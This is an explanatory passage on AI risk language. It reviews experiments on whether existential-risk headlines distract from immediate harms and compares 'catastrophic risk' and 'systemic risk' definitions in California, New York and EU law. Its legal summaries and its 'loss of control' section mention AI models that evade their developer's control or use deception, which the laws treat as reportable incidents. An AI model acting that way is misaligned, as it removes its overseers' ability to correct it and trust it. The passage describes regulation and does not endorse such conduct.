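Headlines about existential risk mostly did not lower people's ratings of AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a whole point. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18. In the third experiment, the rises were 0.25 for existential disaster and 0.12 for immediate harms, and the second was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

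One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, so chance alone would produce about three significant results before any correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 on the same question, which was indistinguishable from no effect. The evidence is therefore against distraction, but a little less clearly than the paper's title suggests.

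In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This agrees with the Seismic results. Researchers who study how people respond to loaded words also use them. Hoes, announcing the paper, wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted the finding but called that phrase "totally inappropriate".

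The experiments measured how reading a few headlines once affected answers given soon afterwards, so they could not capture any effect of years of coverage. More importantly, the rating scales did not require participants to choose between concerns. A participant could raise their ratings for extinction and biased hiring software by two points each.

If a foundation with £10 million a year to spend on AI moves £5 million from research on bias to research on extinction, bias research loses that money, even if the public cares about bias as much as before. But if the £5 million comes from a new donor who would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, bias research loses nothing. Legislators also have limited time, and regulators have a limited number of inspectors. Hoes and Gilardi did not study policymakers, the group the House of Lords was worried about, and few of the people who make these decisions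 probably took part in their online survey.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

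Concern about existential risk does not seem to dominate American state AI law. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that most state AI laws and bills deal with matters such as bias and discrimination. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year, only some of which were about the most advanced models. This doesn't rule out that existential risk distracted legislators from other issues, because nobody knows which laws they would have passed if they had never heard of it.

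### From "extinction" to "catastrophic risk"

The best-known official-sounding sentence about AI risk came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Published in May 2023 and signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, it said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Although "extinction" leaves out the disasters in Bostrom's category of existential risk that people would survive, it is a plain word that anyone can understand.

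Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to get public attention for the risk, but they find that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards. The statement may have had more effect on governments. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and before the European Parliament by the time of the British government's AI summit in November 2023.

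Lawmakers then chose other words. California enacted SB 53, its law on "frontier" AI models, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

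- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

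The number 50 is largely arbitrary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, but by September 2025 it gave the threshold as more than 50. In Bostrom's grid, an accident that killed 51 people would belong in the local row, far from the cell marked X. An AI that killed everyone would also pass the threshold, so the law covers extinction without mentioning it.

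A low threshold is more practical because a court can count 51 victims but could not determine whether humanity had lost most of its potential. Governments could also learn from an accident of this size, which they could not do after an existential disaster.

Several parts of Bostrom's category fall outside California's definition. The law requires a "single incident", which excludes the accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh describes. A permanent halt to progress is also excluded, because it would injure nobody. So are risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a future government changed the law to permit it and then used AI to make itself impossible to remove, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition but not a catastrophic risk under California's.

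### New York changes its word

New York's legislature first used a different term, "critical harm". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The act forbade large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

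Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had already agreed with the legislature on changes to bring the act into line with California's law. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

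The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and copies California's definition almost word for word. The new term sounds graver, but its casualty threshold is half the old one. The amended text also drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. It keeps a stricter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, 72 hours rather than 15 days. Legislators changed the term to match California's law, so the change is poor evidence that they found one term more alarming than the other.

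### Europe's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread widely. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

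Companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show how they deal with these risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

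The drafting of this list is the closest these laws come to a case of dramatic dangers distracting from harms such as discrimination. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights, which the final list omits. The code therefore no longer guarantees these infringements a place among the listed risks, but it still expects companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafters may have been responding to fears of catastrophe, lobbying by companies or the difficulty of measuring such infringements, and the change itself does not show which.

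| Text | Term | What counts | Relation to Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction | The end of humanity | Leaves out permanent losses that people survive |
| California and amended New York laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Includes far smaller disasters, but leaves out gradual losses and lawful federal activity |
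| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | Can include gradual losses, but does not single out permanent ones |

The American and European definitions do not include permanence, which is of little use to a regulator who has to decide whether a company may have broken the law this year.

### "Loss of control"

The old fear of unFriendly AI appears in these laws as "loss of control". California's legislature lists it among its reasons for acting, along with hacking and biological attacks, and the European code lists it as one of its four risks. The phrase does not suggest a hostile machine, as "unFriendly" does, and it also covers an AI that evades its developer's control without being a superintelligence.

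"Loss of control" also covers less than Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" did. An AI that obeys its owner and helps poison a city is still under control. The state laws treat that case separately, as help with a weapon. In both states, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone, the developer may still have to report it if the model used deception in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

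On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also spoke of control, in remarks his office published under a heading that included the words "humans must remain in control of AI". Burnham warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. This describes Good's intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on humans no longer directing the process. Burnham asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and Britain plans to seek that agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.
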